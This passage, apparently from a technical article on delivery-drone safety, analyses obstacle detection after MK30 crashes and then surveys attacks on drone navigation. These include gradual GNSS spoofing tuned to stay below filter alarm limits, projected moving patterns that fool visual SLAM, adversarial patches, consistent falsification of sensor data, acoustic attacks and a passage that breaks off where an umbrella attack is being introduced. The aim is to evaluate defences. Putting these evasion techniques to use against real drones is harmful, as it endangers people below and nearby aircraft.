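Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking. FLYING gives the MK30's top cruising speed as 73 miles an hour, or 32.6 metres a second. With an assumed delay of half a second and assumed braking of 5 metres per second squared:

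`d = 32.6 × 0.5 + 32.6²/(2 × 5) ≈ 16 + 106 ≈ 123 metres`

The real stopping distance may be longer, since the change from winged flight to a hover normally takes about 30 seconds. With half the deceleration, the drone would need 229 metres to stop. Going round or over the obstacle takes less room than stopping. With a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the drone moves 10 metres aside in 2 seconds, so it needs about 82 metres, including the delay.

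How large the obstacle looks at such distances follows from simple geometry. An object of thickness D at distance Z covers w pixels in the image, where f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels:

`w = fD/Z`

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 6-millimetre cable 10 metres away covers 1,000 × 0.006/10, or 0.6 of a pixel. At 123 metres it covers 0.05 of a pixel. The camera would need a focal length of 41,000 pixels for the cable to be two pixels wide at that distance. If its images were originally 1,280 pixels wide, they would then have to be about 52,000 pixels wide to keep the same field of view.

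A crane is much easier to see. A solid boom one metre thick would cover about 8 pixels at 123 metres, which a forward-facing camera should pick up in clear air. But the last 67 feet at the top of the Tolleson crane were an open lattice, and both drones probably hit this part if the operator's heights are right. Bars 10 centimetres thick would each cover less than a pixel at 123 metres, with buildings or sky showing between them.

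Image resolution is probably not the main problem in the cable strikes. The MK30 climbs from 13 to 197 feet in 30 seconds, an average of 1.9 metres a second. At that speed, with the same assumed delay and braking, it could stop in about 1.3 metres. A cable 2 metres away would be 3 pixels wide, enough to detect if a camera were pointing at it. A camera that pointed only downwards would not show a cable above the drone. The software may also have detected the cable but not responded to it, or calculated that the propellers would clear it.

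### Why thin objects are hard to detect

An object narrower than a pixel still shows in the image because it darkens or brightens the pixels it crosses. Suppose a cable is half as bright as the sky behind it. At 10 metres, it covers 0.6 of a pixel and dims that pixel by 30%. At 123 metres, it dims a pixel by about 2.4%, which is hardly more than the random noise of a camera whose pixel values typically vary by 2%.

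Software can recover some of the cable's faint signal by averaging pixels along its length. Averaging n pixels reduces random noise by a factor of √n, so averaging 400 cuts 2% noise to 0.1%, and a dimming of 2.4% then stands out clearly. But the cable's position isn't known in advance, so the software has to try many possible lines. In a garden, many of those lines are gutters, branches, fences and roof edges.

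Finding a line in an image also doesn't give its distance. To measure distance, stereo vision has to match the same point in two images. If the cameras sit side by side and the cable runs horizontally, every stretch of cable looks like the next, so the software cannot tell which points match. A second pair of cameras, mounted one above the other, would solve this for horizontal cables but have the same problem with vertical ones.

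Lidar doesn't require such matching, but there are gaps between its pulses. Pulses sent 0.2 degrees apart are 3.5 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 43 centimetres apart at 123 metres, so a 6-millimetre cable parallel to the scan can lie between two rows of them. A pulse that hits the cable returns only a weak echo, because most of the light goes past. Accepting weaker echoes would also mean detecting more raindrops, as may have happened at Pendleton.

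### Misses and false alarms

People are not reliable at this task either. In its comments to the FAA, AOPA cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University that modelled whether pilots flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports would see a small drone. The probability was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones of the size that hobbyists fly. The study covered drones in open air, and a cable against a hedge has even less contrast.

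A detector that rarely misses anything is easy to build if false alarms are acceptable. As an illustration, suppose that a cable hangs close to the drone's path on 1 delivery in 100, and that the detector misses 5% of these cables and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other deliveries. With 6,000 deliveries a day, 60 would involve a cable. The detector would catch 57 and miss 3, though not every miss would end in a collision. It would also raise about 119 false alarms, so about two in three alarms would be false.

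Results also depend on whether developers count errors per image or per flight. Take a detector that raises a false alarm on 1% of images and a camera that takes ten images a second. The 27-second descent over a garden gives 270 images, and the probability of at least one false alarm is:

`1 − 0.99²⁷⁰ ≈ 93%`

A drone that aborted at every alarm would complete almost no deliveries, so its software has to wait until it detects an obstacle in several images. This reduces false alarms but adds delay. More images may not correct a miss, because a cable that is invisible against a dark roof in one image is likely to be invisible in the next 50 as well. A low miss rate per image is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the tests also cover thin cables, cluttered backgrounds and poor light, and count misses per approach. The crash in Huntington Woods happened around half an hour before sunset,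 but the one in Waco happened at midday, so poor light cannot explain both.

False alarms are less harmful over a garden, where the drone can hover, look again or take the parcel home. At cruising speed it has to swerve or climb, which could bring it closer to another aircraft. Designers can therefore use a much more sensitive detector close to the ground, where the cables are.

### Better maps, more scans or better sensors

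Michael Healander runs Airspace Link, a company that helps coordinate drone traffic, including Amazon's. After the Huntington Woods crash, he told Javed that some places "aren't mapped well enough". When asked how to prevent another crash, he suggested "more detection on the aircraft itself".

Better maps would help most with permanent obstacles. A cable to a house may hang in the same place for years, so one good survey could protect thousands of flights. Satellite images are too coarse for this, because even when each pixel is 30 centimetres wide on the ground, a 6-millimetre cable covers only a fiftieth of a pixel. An operator would need low-altitude photographs or lidar measurements, or could ask customers whether anything hangs over the garden. After the accident, Amazon reportedly added Brennan's home to a list of addresses that its drones do not serve, which corrects the map for that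 one house.

A map would have been little help in avoiding the crane unless someone had updated it that morning. Official records might not have included the crane either, because the FAA generally requires advance notice of structures away from airports only if they are taller than 200 feet, and this one was about 197 feet tall.

More frequent scans help with obstacles of this kind. If workers raise a crane at a random moment between two scans, it stands unseen for half the interval on average, so halving the interval halves that time. At Tolleson, a scan every two hours would have been enough, because the second scan would have taken place at 08:58, when the crane was already up, 51 minutes before the first strike.

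Rooftop scans are limited by their range. A 200-foot crane at the edge of the MK30's 7.5-mile delivery radius looks only about half as tall as the full moon, and a garden cable would be invisible at that distance. Drones could find some new obstacles themselves by sending back pictures from each flight. If the software recognized a new crane in the pictures from the first drone to pass it, the other drones could be alerted.

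Amazon could also fly the outbound leg as high as the return leg, at about 345 feet. The Tolleson crane could reach 300.6 feet at full extension, so a drone at that height would have cleared it. But outbound drones would then have less separation from returning drones and from crewed aircraft above. That risk is serious in busy airspace, but it is easier to calculate than the chance that a camera misses a lattice structure.

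Onboard sensing is the only one of these measures that can catch an obstacle that appeared five minutes ago, but it is also the hardest to prove reliable. The best place to start improving it is the climb out of the garden, where the drone is slow, can stop in little more than a metre and can tolerate false alarms. An upward-facing camera or lidar would cover the space the drone is about to enter. At 73 miles an hour, the same sensor would give no useful warning of a thin cable, so in the cruise the drone still depends on someone having already found the obstacle.

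## When satellite positioning is blocked, reflected or falsified

The drone that crashed in Richardson may have had the apartment wall on its map but miscalculated its own position. Satellite positioning can produce this kind of error among tall buildings even when nobody interferes, and an attacker can produce it deliberately.

### How a street distorts a position

A building hides every satellite lower in the sky than its roofline. If a drone is in the middle of a street 30 metres wide, with roofs 25 metres above it on both sides, it can't see satellites straight across the street that are less than about 59 degrees above the horizon. Satellites in line with the street stay in view. An MK30 cruising at about 61 metres is above most roofs of this kind, so it would lose satellites mainly during the descent, when it most needs an accurate position.

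The signal from a hidden satellite can still reach the drone by bouncing off the opposite wall. If the satellite is directly across the street, the reflected signal travels further than the direct one by:

`extra path = 2d cos(e)`

Here d is the distance to the reflecting wall and e is the satellite's angle above the horizon. With the wall 15 metres away and the satellite at 40 degrees, the reflected signal travels an extra 23 metres, so the satellite seems that much further away than it is.

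The position error can be larger than that. Suppose that all the other usable satellites are overhead or in line with the street. They determine the drone's height, its position along the street and the error of the receiver's clock, but not its position across the street. That depends on the reflected signal alone, so the error is:

`position error = 2d cos(e) / cos(e) = 2d`

In the example this is 30 metres. The computed position is the drone's mirror image, as far behind the wall as the drone is in front of it.

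Receivers can compare satellites with one another and discard one that doesn't fit, but in this case nothing contradicts the reflected signal. The innovation test is a better defence, because a 30-metre jump is far above the limit of about 6.7 metres in the earlier example. But a drone hovering over a delivery point may receive the same reflection for as long as it stays there. By default, PX4 eventually resets to the satellite position if it has no other source of position. The drone would then try to correct its apparent position by flying away from the wall, towards the building on the other side. This would increase the error, because the mirrored position moves in the opposite direction to the drone.

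This case is worse than is typical. The error is smaller when the direct signal also arrives, as it often does, or when the receiver can use extra satellites high above the roofs. It also depends on the wall material, because glass reflects differently from brick. The error can therefore change within a few metres of flight, so a single accuracy figure for a city is a poor guide to the error in a particular courtyard.

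### Why jamming is easier to notice

Satellite signals are very faint when they reach a drone, so even a weak transmitter nearby can drown them out. The receiver then loses the satellites and stops reporting positions. The autopilot can detect this and start a fail-safe procedure.

A drone's fail-safe may not work when signals are jammed. Sharifi and colleagues list constant jamming as a threat to the control link, telemetry and satellite positioning. A drone that loses its control link may try to return home, but most small drones need GPS to do so. A jammer that covers both the control and GPS frequencies causes the emergency and disables the response, which is a common-cause failure. Hovering isn't much safer, because without a position from another sensor the drone drifts with the wind.

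In October 2018, dozens of drones fell into Hong Kong's harbour during a light show. According to press reports, the organisers blamed GPS jamming. Their explanation is weaker evidence than an accident investigator's finding, partly because it makes someone else responsible.

Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver keeps working. It may report plenty of satellites and a small expected error while giving a false position. Civil GPS signals are unencrypted, so an attacker can imitate them. Sharifi and colleagues also describe a weakness in the receiver's automatic gain control, which may make spoofing easier by adjusting amplification to compensate for changes in signal strength.

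### A drift too slow for the alarm

A spoofer that suddenly moved a drone's position by 20 metres would probably fail the innovation test. Moving it gradually is more effective. Suppose that a drone is hovering, that its filter has a gain K of 0.3 and that the alarm limit is 2 metres. The false position moves by 0.2 metres at each update, and the filter follows it. The innovation then changes as follows:

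`next innovation = (1 − K) × innovation + drift`

It starts at 0.2 metres, rises to 0.34 and then 0.44, and settles at:

`drift / K = 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67 metres`

This is a third of the alarm limit, so the test never rejects a reading. After 100 updates, which take 20 seconds at five updates a second, the false position is 20 metres from the true one and the estimate is 19.5 metres wrong. A drone trying to hold its position would by then have flown almost 20 metres in the opposite direction.

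With these settings, any drift below 0.6 metres per update goes undetected. A lower gain helps, since at K = 0.05 the same drift would push the innovation towards 4 metres and set off the alarm. But the filter would also be slower to correct its own errors with genuine satellite readings.

The example is simplified because its filter estimates only position. A real filter also estimates speed, so it can treat a steady drift as real movement, and the innovation then shrinks further. The attack is easiest to detect at the start, when the false position has to speed up.

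### Checks against other sensors

Accelerometers should reveal a false position that speeds up while the drone does not, but how well this works depends on how accurately the drone measures its tilt. If the false position accelerates at 0.05 metres per second squared, it moves 22.5 metres in 30 seconds. A tilt error of 0.3 degrees produces the same apparent acceleration, because the navigation filter counts a small part of gravity as movement. A filter that allows for tilt errors of this size can't reliably distinguish the two.

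Adding a camera gives the filter another measurement of movement. In *A Security-Aware Edge Artificial Intelligence Framework for Robust Autonomous Decision-Making*, Silva (2026) tested this combination on a 1.8-kilogram quadcopter running PX4. The software compared satellite, inertial and camera data using an innovation test, with the limit set so that normal readings should stay below it 99% of the time. Silva made 20 flights of about five minutes for each type of attack. The system detected 92% of the spoofing attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 4.1% and an average delay of 180 milliseconds.

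The delay of 180 milliseconds is suspiciously short for a gradual attack. In that time, the drift in the example above would have moved the position by about 20 centimetres, too little to stand out. Silva does not say how fast the false position moved, but it was probably much faster. The result is therefore good evidence that the defence works against fast spoofing, but weak evidence that it works against gradual spoofing. Silva also inserted the false positions into the data stream instead of transmitting false signals, so the test did not include the receiver's own response to an attack.

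The false-alarm rate of 4.1% is high, since a well-tuned test at the 99% level should flag about 1% of normal readings. The filter may have been set for less noise than the sensors produced. After an alarm, Silva's drone hovers by default and returns home if the problem lasts more than two seconds. Returning home is a poor response to spoofing unless the drone has another reliable source of position, because it would be navigating by the false one.

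Digital signatures could prevent some of these attacks. They let a receiver verify that a message's content came from the system's operator, and Europe's Galileo satellites have begun to broadcast them. But a receiver calculates its position from when signals arrive as well as what they contain, so an attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them late could shift the position without invalidating the signatures. A signal reflected by a wall also carries a valid signature, and jamming blocks signed signals too.

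### Luring a drone towards an obstacle

If spoofing can evade every check, navigation software that tolerates some position error would help. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) tested this in simulation with a drone that had to reach a destination while avoiding moving obstacles. The drone used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

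The simulated drone got its own position from GNSS and the obstacles' positions from their radio broadcasts. It calculated its distance to each obstacle from these positions, so a false GNSS position also made those distances false. The attack shifted the drone's apparent position directly away from the nearest obstacle. If the true distance were 5 metres and the shift 4 metres, the drone would calculate 9 metres and be less likely to turn away. The shift began only near an obstacle and grew gradually to at most 8 metres. Panda and colleagues chose these limits because a sudden jump would conflict with the receiver's internal checks and with the inertial data.

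To prepare the drone, they exposed it to increasingly strong disturbances of its input data, but not to spoofing. The learning software includes a critic, which estimates the future reward, Q, of an action. Its error at each step is:

`error = reward + γ × Q(next step) − Q(this step)`

Here γ gives later rewards less weight. At each new level of disturbance, the training kept the spread of these errors close to its value at the previous level. The reasoning is that different attacks change the sensor data in different ways, but all do harm by distorting the critic's estimates, so a drone with stable estimates might cope with an attack it had not encountered before.

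The comparison included one ordinary learned policy and four designed to resist disturbances. Two of the four were trained against interference with their actions, one against bounded errors in its observations, and one against a range of disturbance strengths. Each test consisted of 100 simulated flights.

Under a constant false offset, the adapted policy reached its destination in 99 to 100% of flights. The best of the four robust policies succeeded in only 20 to 24%. The ordinary policy did better than that, but still far worse than the adapted one. Training against one kind of disturbance evidently gives little protection against another and may even do harm.

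The luring attack rarely stopped a drone from arriving, so the policies differed mainly in their routes. The adapted policy's median number of steps was up to about 22% lower than that of the best robust alternative. It also had the smallest gap between perceived and true clearance at every traffic level. Panda and colleagues interpret this as a more accurate picture of the risk. A simpler possible explanation is that the policy keeps its distance from obstacles or passes them sooner. The attack changes the drone's input directly and only near obstacles, so either behavior can narrow the gap without the policy recognizing that anything is false.

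Several things remain unproved:

- A flight counted as successful if the drone arrived within 500 steps, even if it had come too close to an obstacle on the way. The near-perfect score is therefore not a safety record.
- The simulation gave the false position straight to the navigation policy. It assumed that a gradual attack would escape detection and did not run the checks that might have caught it.
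- The study chose among versions of the adapted policy partly by their results under a small constant spoofing offset. The attack was new to the training but not entirely new to the selection.
- The scale is unclear. The route was about 13 units long and the protective radius 1.5 units, while the largest false offset was 8 metres. If a unit is a metre, the offset was more than half the length of the route.

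Whether the attack works also depends on how the drone measures distance. A false satellite position would mislead a drone that avoids buildings by comparing its GNSS position with their locations on a stored map, but not one that measures the distance to obstacles directly with a camera or lidar.

### Finding the way by satellite image

A camera can also replace satellite positioning for a while. The drone compares the ground below with stored satellite images. This does not depend on the satellite receiver, so it works under jamming. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed one such system, Bearing-UAV, in *Beyond Matching to Tiles*.

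Older systems divide the satellite image into tiles, find the one most like the camera view and use its centre as the drone's position. With the 64-metre-wide tiles used in this study, choosing the correct tile every time would still give an average error of about 24 metres. Four such systems had errors of 28 to 33 metres. Bearing-UAV instead compares the camera view with four neighbouring tiles at once and calculates a position among them, along with the drone's heading. Its mean error was 8.6 metres in position and 12.9 degrees in heading.

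Liu and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of their four cities:

| City | Terrain | Mean position error | Mean heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large areas of vegetation | 10.3 m | 12.1° |
| B | Dense low-rise buildings | 9.0 m | 10.3° |
| C | Tall buildings and a wide river | 8.7 m | 17.2° |
| D | Mountains, similar scattered buildings | 10.2 m | 15.7° |

City C had the best position result and the worst heading result. Its average doesn't show how errors varied by location. Within the cities, errors tended to be larger around tall buildings, which look different from an angle than from directly above. Forests and rivers also caused trouble because they have few distinct features to match.

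Weather had less effect than terrain. After training on images with artificial weather, the system had a mean position error of 7.5 metres in normal conditions, 8.4 in rain and about 8.6 in both snow and fog. But Liu and colleagues added the weather to the images with software. Real fog can hide the ground completely, and a raindrop on the lens can blur many images in a row.

The camera views came from Google Earth's 3D model of the cities, not from a drone's camera. The test views came from the same places as the training views. Each square of 64 by 64 metres had about 70 training views, so if these were evenly scattered, the nearest one was typically about 4 metres from a test view. The results therefore show how well the system works in a city it has already learned. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it needs further testing in new cities, and they leave moving vehicles and seasonal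 changes in vegetation to future work.

Following a route proved much harder than locating single images. On eight simulated routes of roughly 500 to 1,100 metres, Bearing-UAV completed four, and the older systems completed none. The version trained on artificial weather completed only two, despite its smaller average error, though with eight routes that difference could be chance. The failures plausibly occur because the system uses its last estimated position to choose the next four tiles. If that estimate is far enough off, the system compares the camera view with the wrong part of the city, and the next estimate is likely to be wrong as well. Heading errors add to this, since flying 25 metres at 12.9 degrees off course puts the drone 5.6 metres to the side.

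An error of 8 metres may be acceptable at cruising height, but it is too large for choosing a spot in a garden. On arrival, the drone would need its cameras or lidar to find a safe place. Image matching could also be used to check GNSS, but it would expose only large false offsets. About 89% of Bearing-UAV's estimates were within 15 metres of the true position, so an alarm set at 15 metres would go off falsely on roughly one reading in nine. Waiting for several bad readings in a row would reduce the false alarms, but less so over a forest or a river, where consecutive estimates may all be wrong for the same reason. The check also works only if the camera shows the real ground, and an attacker can mislead a camera with false images.

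## Images and sounds that mislead a drone about its position

When a drone climbs, the wall in front of it slides down in its camera image. Navigation software measures such shifts to estimate how the drone has moved. This estimate relies on the wall being still. If an attacker projects a pattern that moves down the wall, a hovering drone may calculate that it is climbing, and descend to compensate.

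### How a camera measures movement

Visual odometry adds up the movements between one image and the next. Visual SLAM also builds a map, which helps it correct errors that have accumulated. Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, describe the steps of ORB-SLAM3, a widely used open-source program:

1. Pick features. The software compares each pixel with 16 pixels around it. If nine in a row differ clearly from it in brightness, the pixel counts as a corner.
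2. Match them. It stores a short description of each corner's surroundings and looks for the same description in the next image.
3. Infer motion. It calculates which camera movement best explains how the matched corners shifted.
4. Build the map. It works out where the corners are in space from several views, then adjusts their positions and the camera's path until both fit the images.
5. Recognise places. If the drone returns to a place it has seen before, the software compares the old position with the new one and corrects the map.

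False images can mislead programs that estimate position from camera images at the first step, when the programs choose which visual features to track. *Adversary is on the Road* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that these programs choose features based on how well they can be tracked, without checking whether the features are genuine.

The main protection is the third step, in which the software looks for a movement shared by most features and discards those that don't fit. This works against a passing car that fills a small part of the image. But if most features are false and move together, the software may keep them and discard those from the real surroundings. The fourth step then builds a map around the false movement. The fifth could expose the error, but only if the drone returns to a familiar place and recognises it correctly. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual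 Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) covers attacks on that recognition. Such attacks can also damage the map.

The third step has another weakness. For a sideways or vertical movement, the geometry is:

`movement = image shift × distance / f`

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A single camera measures only the shift, which can be the same for a small movement close to a wall and a large one further away, so the software has to assume a scale or get one from another sensor.

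### Phantom Path

Phantom Path, an attack by Ebine and colleagues, projects a black-and-white video whose pattern moves steadily in one direction. The attacker needs no access to the drone's computer, but must know the drone's route, know that it uses ORB-SLAM3, and set up the projection beforehand. The study's example is a security drone patrolling indoors, where few people are around to notice.

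No drone flew in this study. In the first two tests, one simulated and one with a real camera, the camera stood still in front of a screen for 30 seconds, so the correct estimate was no movement. In the simulated test, the error reached about 125 metres. In the real-camera test, the two patterns that worked produced errors of 124 to 252 metres.

A third pattern, a checkerboard, failed because ORB-SLAM3 could not start. ORB-SLAM3 detects a corner where at least nine consecutive pixels in a ring of 16 differ from the pixel at the centre. Where four squares meet, the ring alternates between black and white about every four pixels, so it never has nine in a row that differ from the centre.

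The 252-metre figure is probably not in real metres. If the software had used the correct distance to the screen, it should have calculated roughly the same movement from every distance. But for one pattern at noon, the error fell from 231 metres with the screen 0.8 metres away to 152 metres with the screen 1.3 metres away. Error multiplied by distance stayed nearly constant, between 184 and 200, as it would for a single camera with an assumed scale. The test is good evidence that the software accepted a false movement for half a minute, but weak evidence of how far a drone would stray.

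The results from the simulated camera also gave some support to the majority explanation. With one pattern, the error fell from 81 metres when the screen filled 54% of the view to 13 metres when it filled 46%. But with another pattern, the error was still 93 metres at 46%, so half the view is not a sharp limit. The error was larger at noon than at night in 7 of the 12 pairs of measurements, which doesn't support Ebine and colleagues' conclusion that the attack was slightly stronger at night.

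The closed-loop test, in which the position estimate steered the drone, took place in a simulated warehouse. The drone started on the ground 60 metres from a screen, with a planned height of 3 metres and a top speed of 5 metres a second. As it approached, the pattern on the screen moved down, so the software calculated that the drone was climbing and the controller sent it lower. With a screen 12 metres wide and 9 metres high, the drone ended about 70 metres below its starting point, although the study's conclusion gives about 60. Smaller screens had less effect.

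Since the drone started on the ground, the simulation must have let it pass through the floor. A real drone would have crashed after dropping 3 metres. The simulation also used a simplified model of flight and a steering method that few drones use. It is still useful because it showed that the controller turned a false movement into a real one in the direction the attacker chose.

Ebine and colleagues propose two defences: adding inertial or lidar data, and removing moving objects from the images before the software picks its features. They have reservations about adding sensor data because lidar is heavy and extra sensors reduce flight time. That is a weak argument against inertial data, since a typical small drone already carries an inertial unit and ORB-SLAM3 can use one.

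An inertial unit should easily detect the attack as tested. A drone starting from a standstill would need a steady acceleration of 0.56 metres per second squared to travel 252 metres in 30 seconds, and the accelerometers would register none of it. A tilt error would have to be about 3.3 degrees, eleven times the error in the earlier spoofing example, to hide that much sideways acceleration. A false climb is even easier to detect, because a small tilt error hardly affects the measured vertical acceleration and the barometer would show no matching fall in pressure.

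Removing moving objects is hard when a false pattern fills most of the view, because the software needs other evidence to determine whether the pattern or the drone is moving. Even if it determines this correctly, it may have too few real features left to track. *BatMobility* (2023) notes that visual odometry and visual SLAM fail in the dark and over surfaces without trackable detail, such as smooth concrete. A drone that discards a false image therefore needs another way to hold its position.

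### Patches, falsified data and sound

Attacks can use still images instead of video, and can target sensors other than cameras. Nemcovsky, Yaakoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, used still patterns against a learned visual odometry model. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023), in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, falsified images and other sensor data together to avoid setting off an alarm. Shor, Baskin and Bronstein (2025), in *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization*, attacked a drone that finds its position by sound.

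| Experiment | Setting | What the attacker knew or controlled | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemcovsky and colleagues | Computer-generated city; indoor footage from a small drone | The complete odometry model | On new routes, 61% of the distance after 10 m in the city and 19% after 1.56 m indoors |
| Khazraei and colleagues | Simulated drone following a vehicle or landing on it | Live images and sensor data, which the attacker could replace; a model of the drone's motion | 3 m while following, 1 m while landing |
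| Shor and colleagues | Computed sound in models of rooms, with one fixed loudspeaker | The complete localisation model and the room's acoustics | 37.4% of the scaled room size, up from 4.87% |

The city patch resembled a large advertising board on a building. It covered about 22% of the camera's view, much less than Phantom Path seemed to need in simulation. A smaller patch may be enough because a learned model can calculate movement from the whole image without taking a vote among separate features. Random patterns slightly reduced the error, so a conspicuous board alone was not enough to increase it.

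A patch designed for one route produced an error of 103% after 10 metres, compared with 61% for a general patch on new routes. When the odometry steered the simulated drone, the error with a patch reached 71% after 45 metres, but it was already large without one. The indoor footage came from a real drone, but the method calculates how a patch would look in each image, so the drone does not appear to have flown past a printed patch.

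The attack by Khazraei and colleagues is harder to detect because it keeps the false data consistent. The attacker starts with a tiny false change in the drone's state, then uses the equations of flight to calculate how that change would develop. For each sensor, the attacker sends:

`false reading = real reading + h(x − s) − h(x)`

Here x is the attacker's estimate of the drone's true state, s is the false displacement, and h converts a state into the reading it should produce. The attacker also redraws the camera image so that the marker on the vehicle appears where it would if the false state were true.

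An initial tilt of 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, would make a drone drift about 3 metres sideways in 8 seconds, which is slow enough to look like ordinary flight. In the simulation, an innovation test and a learned detector both raised alarms about 1% of the time at this tilt, as often as without an attack. When the initial tilt was ten times as large, the alarm rates were 26 to 79%. The error stopped at 3 metres because the vehicle left the camera's view, so the experiment did not find the largest displacement that could escape detection.

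Comparing sensors worked when the attacker falsified only the images. In one of the two tasks, the innovation test raised an alarm 1% of the time for a displacement of 0.2 metres, 79% for 0.4 metres and 100% for 0.6 metres. Fusion therefore limited an image-only attack to a few tens of centimetres, but it failed when the attacker could also rewrite the other sensors' data.

### A defence that changes the drone's own sound

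The drone in Shor and colleagues' study records the sound of its own rotors with a ring of microphones. Walls reflect this sound differently at each position in a room, and a learned model uses the recording to estimate the drone's position. To mislead the model, an attacker uses a loudspeaker to play frequencies that fit the rotors' cycle, at a limited strength so that they don't simply drown out the rotors.

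An error of 37.4% means the system has lost almost all useful information. If the drone's positions are spread evenly over a square room, always guessing the centre gives an error of 29% or 41%, depending on whether the calculation averages the two coordinates or uses straight-line distance. Moving the loudspeaker made little difference, so the attacker didn't need to place it carefully.

For the defence, the drone changes the timing of its rotors. This shifts its own sound but leaves the loudspeaker's sound unchanged. Suppose the drone delays its rotors by j time steps and records the sound at step j. The rotor sound is then the same as it was at step 0 without a delay, so it cancels when the software subtracts the two recordings:

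`recording(j, delayed by j) − recording(0, no delay) = attack(j) − attack(0)`

Repeating this for every step reveals the attacker's waveform, apart from a constant that made little difference in the tests. After the software subtracted the waveform, the error fell below 6%.

The method takes several seconds for each waveform. It assumes that the rotors turn at equal, constant speeds and that the attacking sound repeats unchanged. A multi-rotor drone in gusty wind must keep changing its rotor speeds to stay level. At 5 metres a second, it would also move 15 metres in 3 seconds, which would change the sound reaching its microphones. The defence is therefore more promising for a drone hovering indoors than for one flying along a street. The localisation method also needs walls close enough to return useful echoes.

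### From a screen indoors to a street

Ebine and colleagues consider Phantom Path unlikely to work outdoors, because ORB-SLAM3 is much less accurate there and they doubt that outdoor drones rely on it. Their argument is reasonable for ORB-SLAM3, but other visual systems also calculate movement from features. The size and brightness of the false image are obstacles that apply to those systems too.

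If a downward-facing camera has a view of 60 by 45 degrees, a false image would have to cover about 1,800 square metres, about a quarter of a football pitch, to fill half the view from the MK30's cruising height of about 61 metres. At 4 metres, roughly the height at which the MK30 releases a parcel, 8 square metres would be enough. The drone also hovers there, so the image would stay in view for longer. This calculation shows where a drone using only a camera would be most exposed, but it does not show that the MK30 itself is vulnerable.

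Daylight would make a projection much fainter. A 4,000-lumen projector covering 8 square metres provides about 500 lux, while direct sunlight provides about 100,000 lux. The projection would therefore brighten sunlit ground by only about half a percent, though it would stand out more in shade or at dusk. The noon tests with the real camera don't show whether a projection on the ground would work in daylight, because they used a white screen about a metre away in a controlled setting.

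The best evidence that printed patterns can mislead a moving camera outdoors comes from a road vehicle. Chen and colleagues drove it past roadside advertisements in which they had hidden repeated dots, so that the software confused one dot with another. Repeated dots cause large errors, but the attacker has less control over the direction of those errors. Phantom Path has to avoid such repetition, because the software must match its pattern correctly to calculate a steady false movement.

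Chen and colleagues report errors of up to 713% across vehicles, robots and recorded datasets. Their attacker can collect images of the place beforehand with the same hardware as the victim, but doesn't need the victim's camera images or its software's internal details. This is more realistic than assuming complete knowledge of the model. A car passes a billboard at a predictable height and angle, but a drone can approach from above, turn and tilt, so a patch designed for one line of approach may lose much of its effect on another.

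Chen and colleagues also built a defence that checks for unusual texture and selects more reliable features across several images. It is better suited to repeated dots than to a moving surface that looks ordinary. In a city, a river or a passing lorry close below a hovering drone could fill much of its view. The resulting error would be an unintended, contextual fault, which a texture check might miss.

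Tests at several levels of difficulty would tell us more than another measurement of maximum error. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) presents a system that searches for the severity of fog, rain or camera faults at which a visual SLAM program fails, and applies it to seven programs. A similar search could vary the size, brightness and viewing angle of a false image. Until someone does this with a flying drone, the evidence supports treating such attacks as plausible near the ground, but not as a demonstrated way to bring down a delivery drone in daylight.

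### When several sensors help

A second sensor helps most if it measures the quantity that the attacker is trying to falsify. Downward-pointing lidar can reveal a false climb. Lidar pointed at a bare, flat wall measures the distance to the wall but gives little evidence of movement along it. Satellite positioning can reveal a large false movement, but not reliably among tall buildings.

Inertial sensors are the most useful check on sudden false movement, though they can miss a slow drift, as they can with satellite spoofing. Attackers can also target the inertial sensors themselves. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes how electromagnetic or acoustic interference can falsify sensor readings. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) gives sound insulation around the inertial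 unit as one countermeasure.

A combined attack succeeds if all the sensors being compared report the same false movement. This is difficult to achieve from outside the system, because the attacker would have to match a projected image to a false satellite signal, and perhaps to a disturbance of the inertial unit, while estimating how the drone was responding. Random interference with two sensors would probably make them disagree and set off an alarm. The attacker described by Khazraei and colleagues avoids this problem by reading and replacing the data inside the system. Protecting the connections between the sensors and the flight computer is therefore as important as adding another sensor.

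A drone can also test its sensors by moving in a way the attacker doesn't expect. Genuine position readings will reflect the movement, but a false signal based on the planned route will not. The rotor defence is similar, in that the drone changes its own sound to distinguish it from the attacker's. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) simulated such a test on a drone whose satellite receiver and lidar were both under attack. The drone added small accelerations to its normal commands and checked whether the suspect readings stayed within the range that its trusted sensors allowed.

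The method detected the false satellite data after 1.7 seconds and the false lidar data after 4.6 seconds in the weaker of two attacks, and after 0.7 and 1.4 seconds in the stronger one. But in the simulation, the barometer and inertial unit were always reliable, and the inertial unit measured speed directly without drift. The attacker knew the drone's normal steering rules but not the added commands. An attacker who could read those commands, or track the drone closely enough, could include the extra movement in the false data.

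The test movements also need room. Tian and colleagues allowed extra accelerations of up to 2 metres per second squared in each direction. At that limit, 1.7 seconds of acceleration in one direction would move the drone almost 3 metres, and the normal controller would only partly counteract the movement. That may be acceptable at cruising height, but over a small garden it could push the drone into the house.

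## An umbrella that draws a following drone closer

A drone that follows a person uses its camera to judge how far away that person is. If it judges wrongly, it may fly at the person while trying to keep its distance. In *FlyTrap*, a study presented at the NDSS computer security conference in February 2026, Xie, Fakih and colleagues used a patterned umbrella to cause this error on purpose. They call this a distance-pulling attack.

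### From camera image to flight command

A typical following drone works in five steps:

1. The user draws a box around the person on a screen, and the software stores that part of the image as a template.
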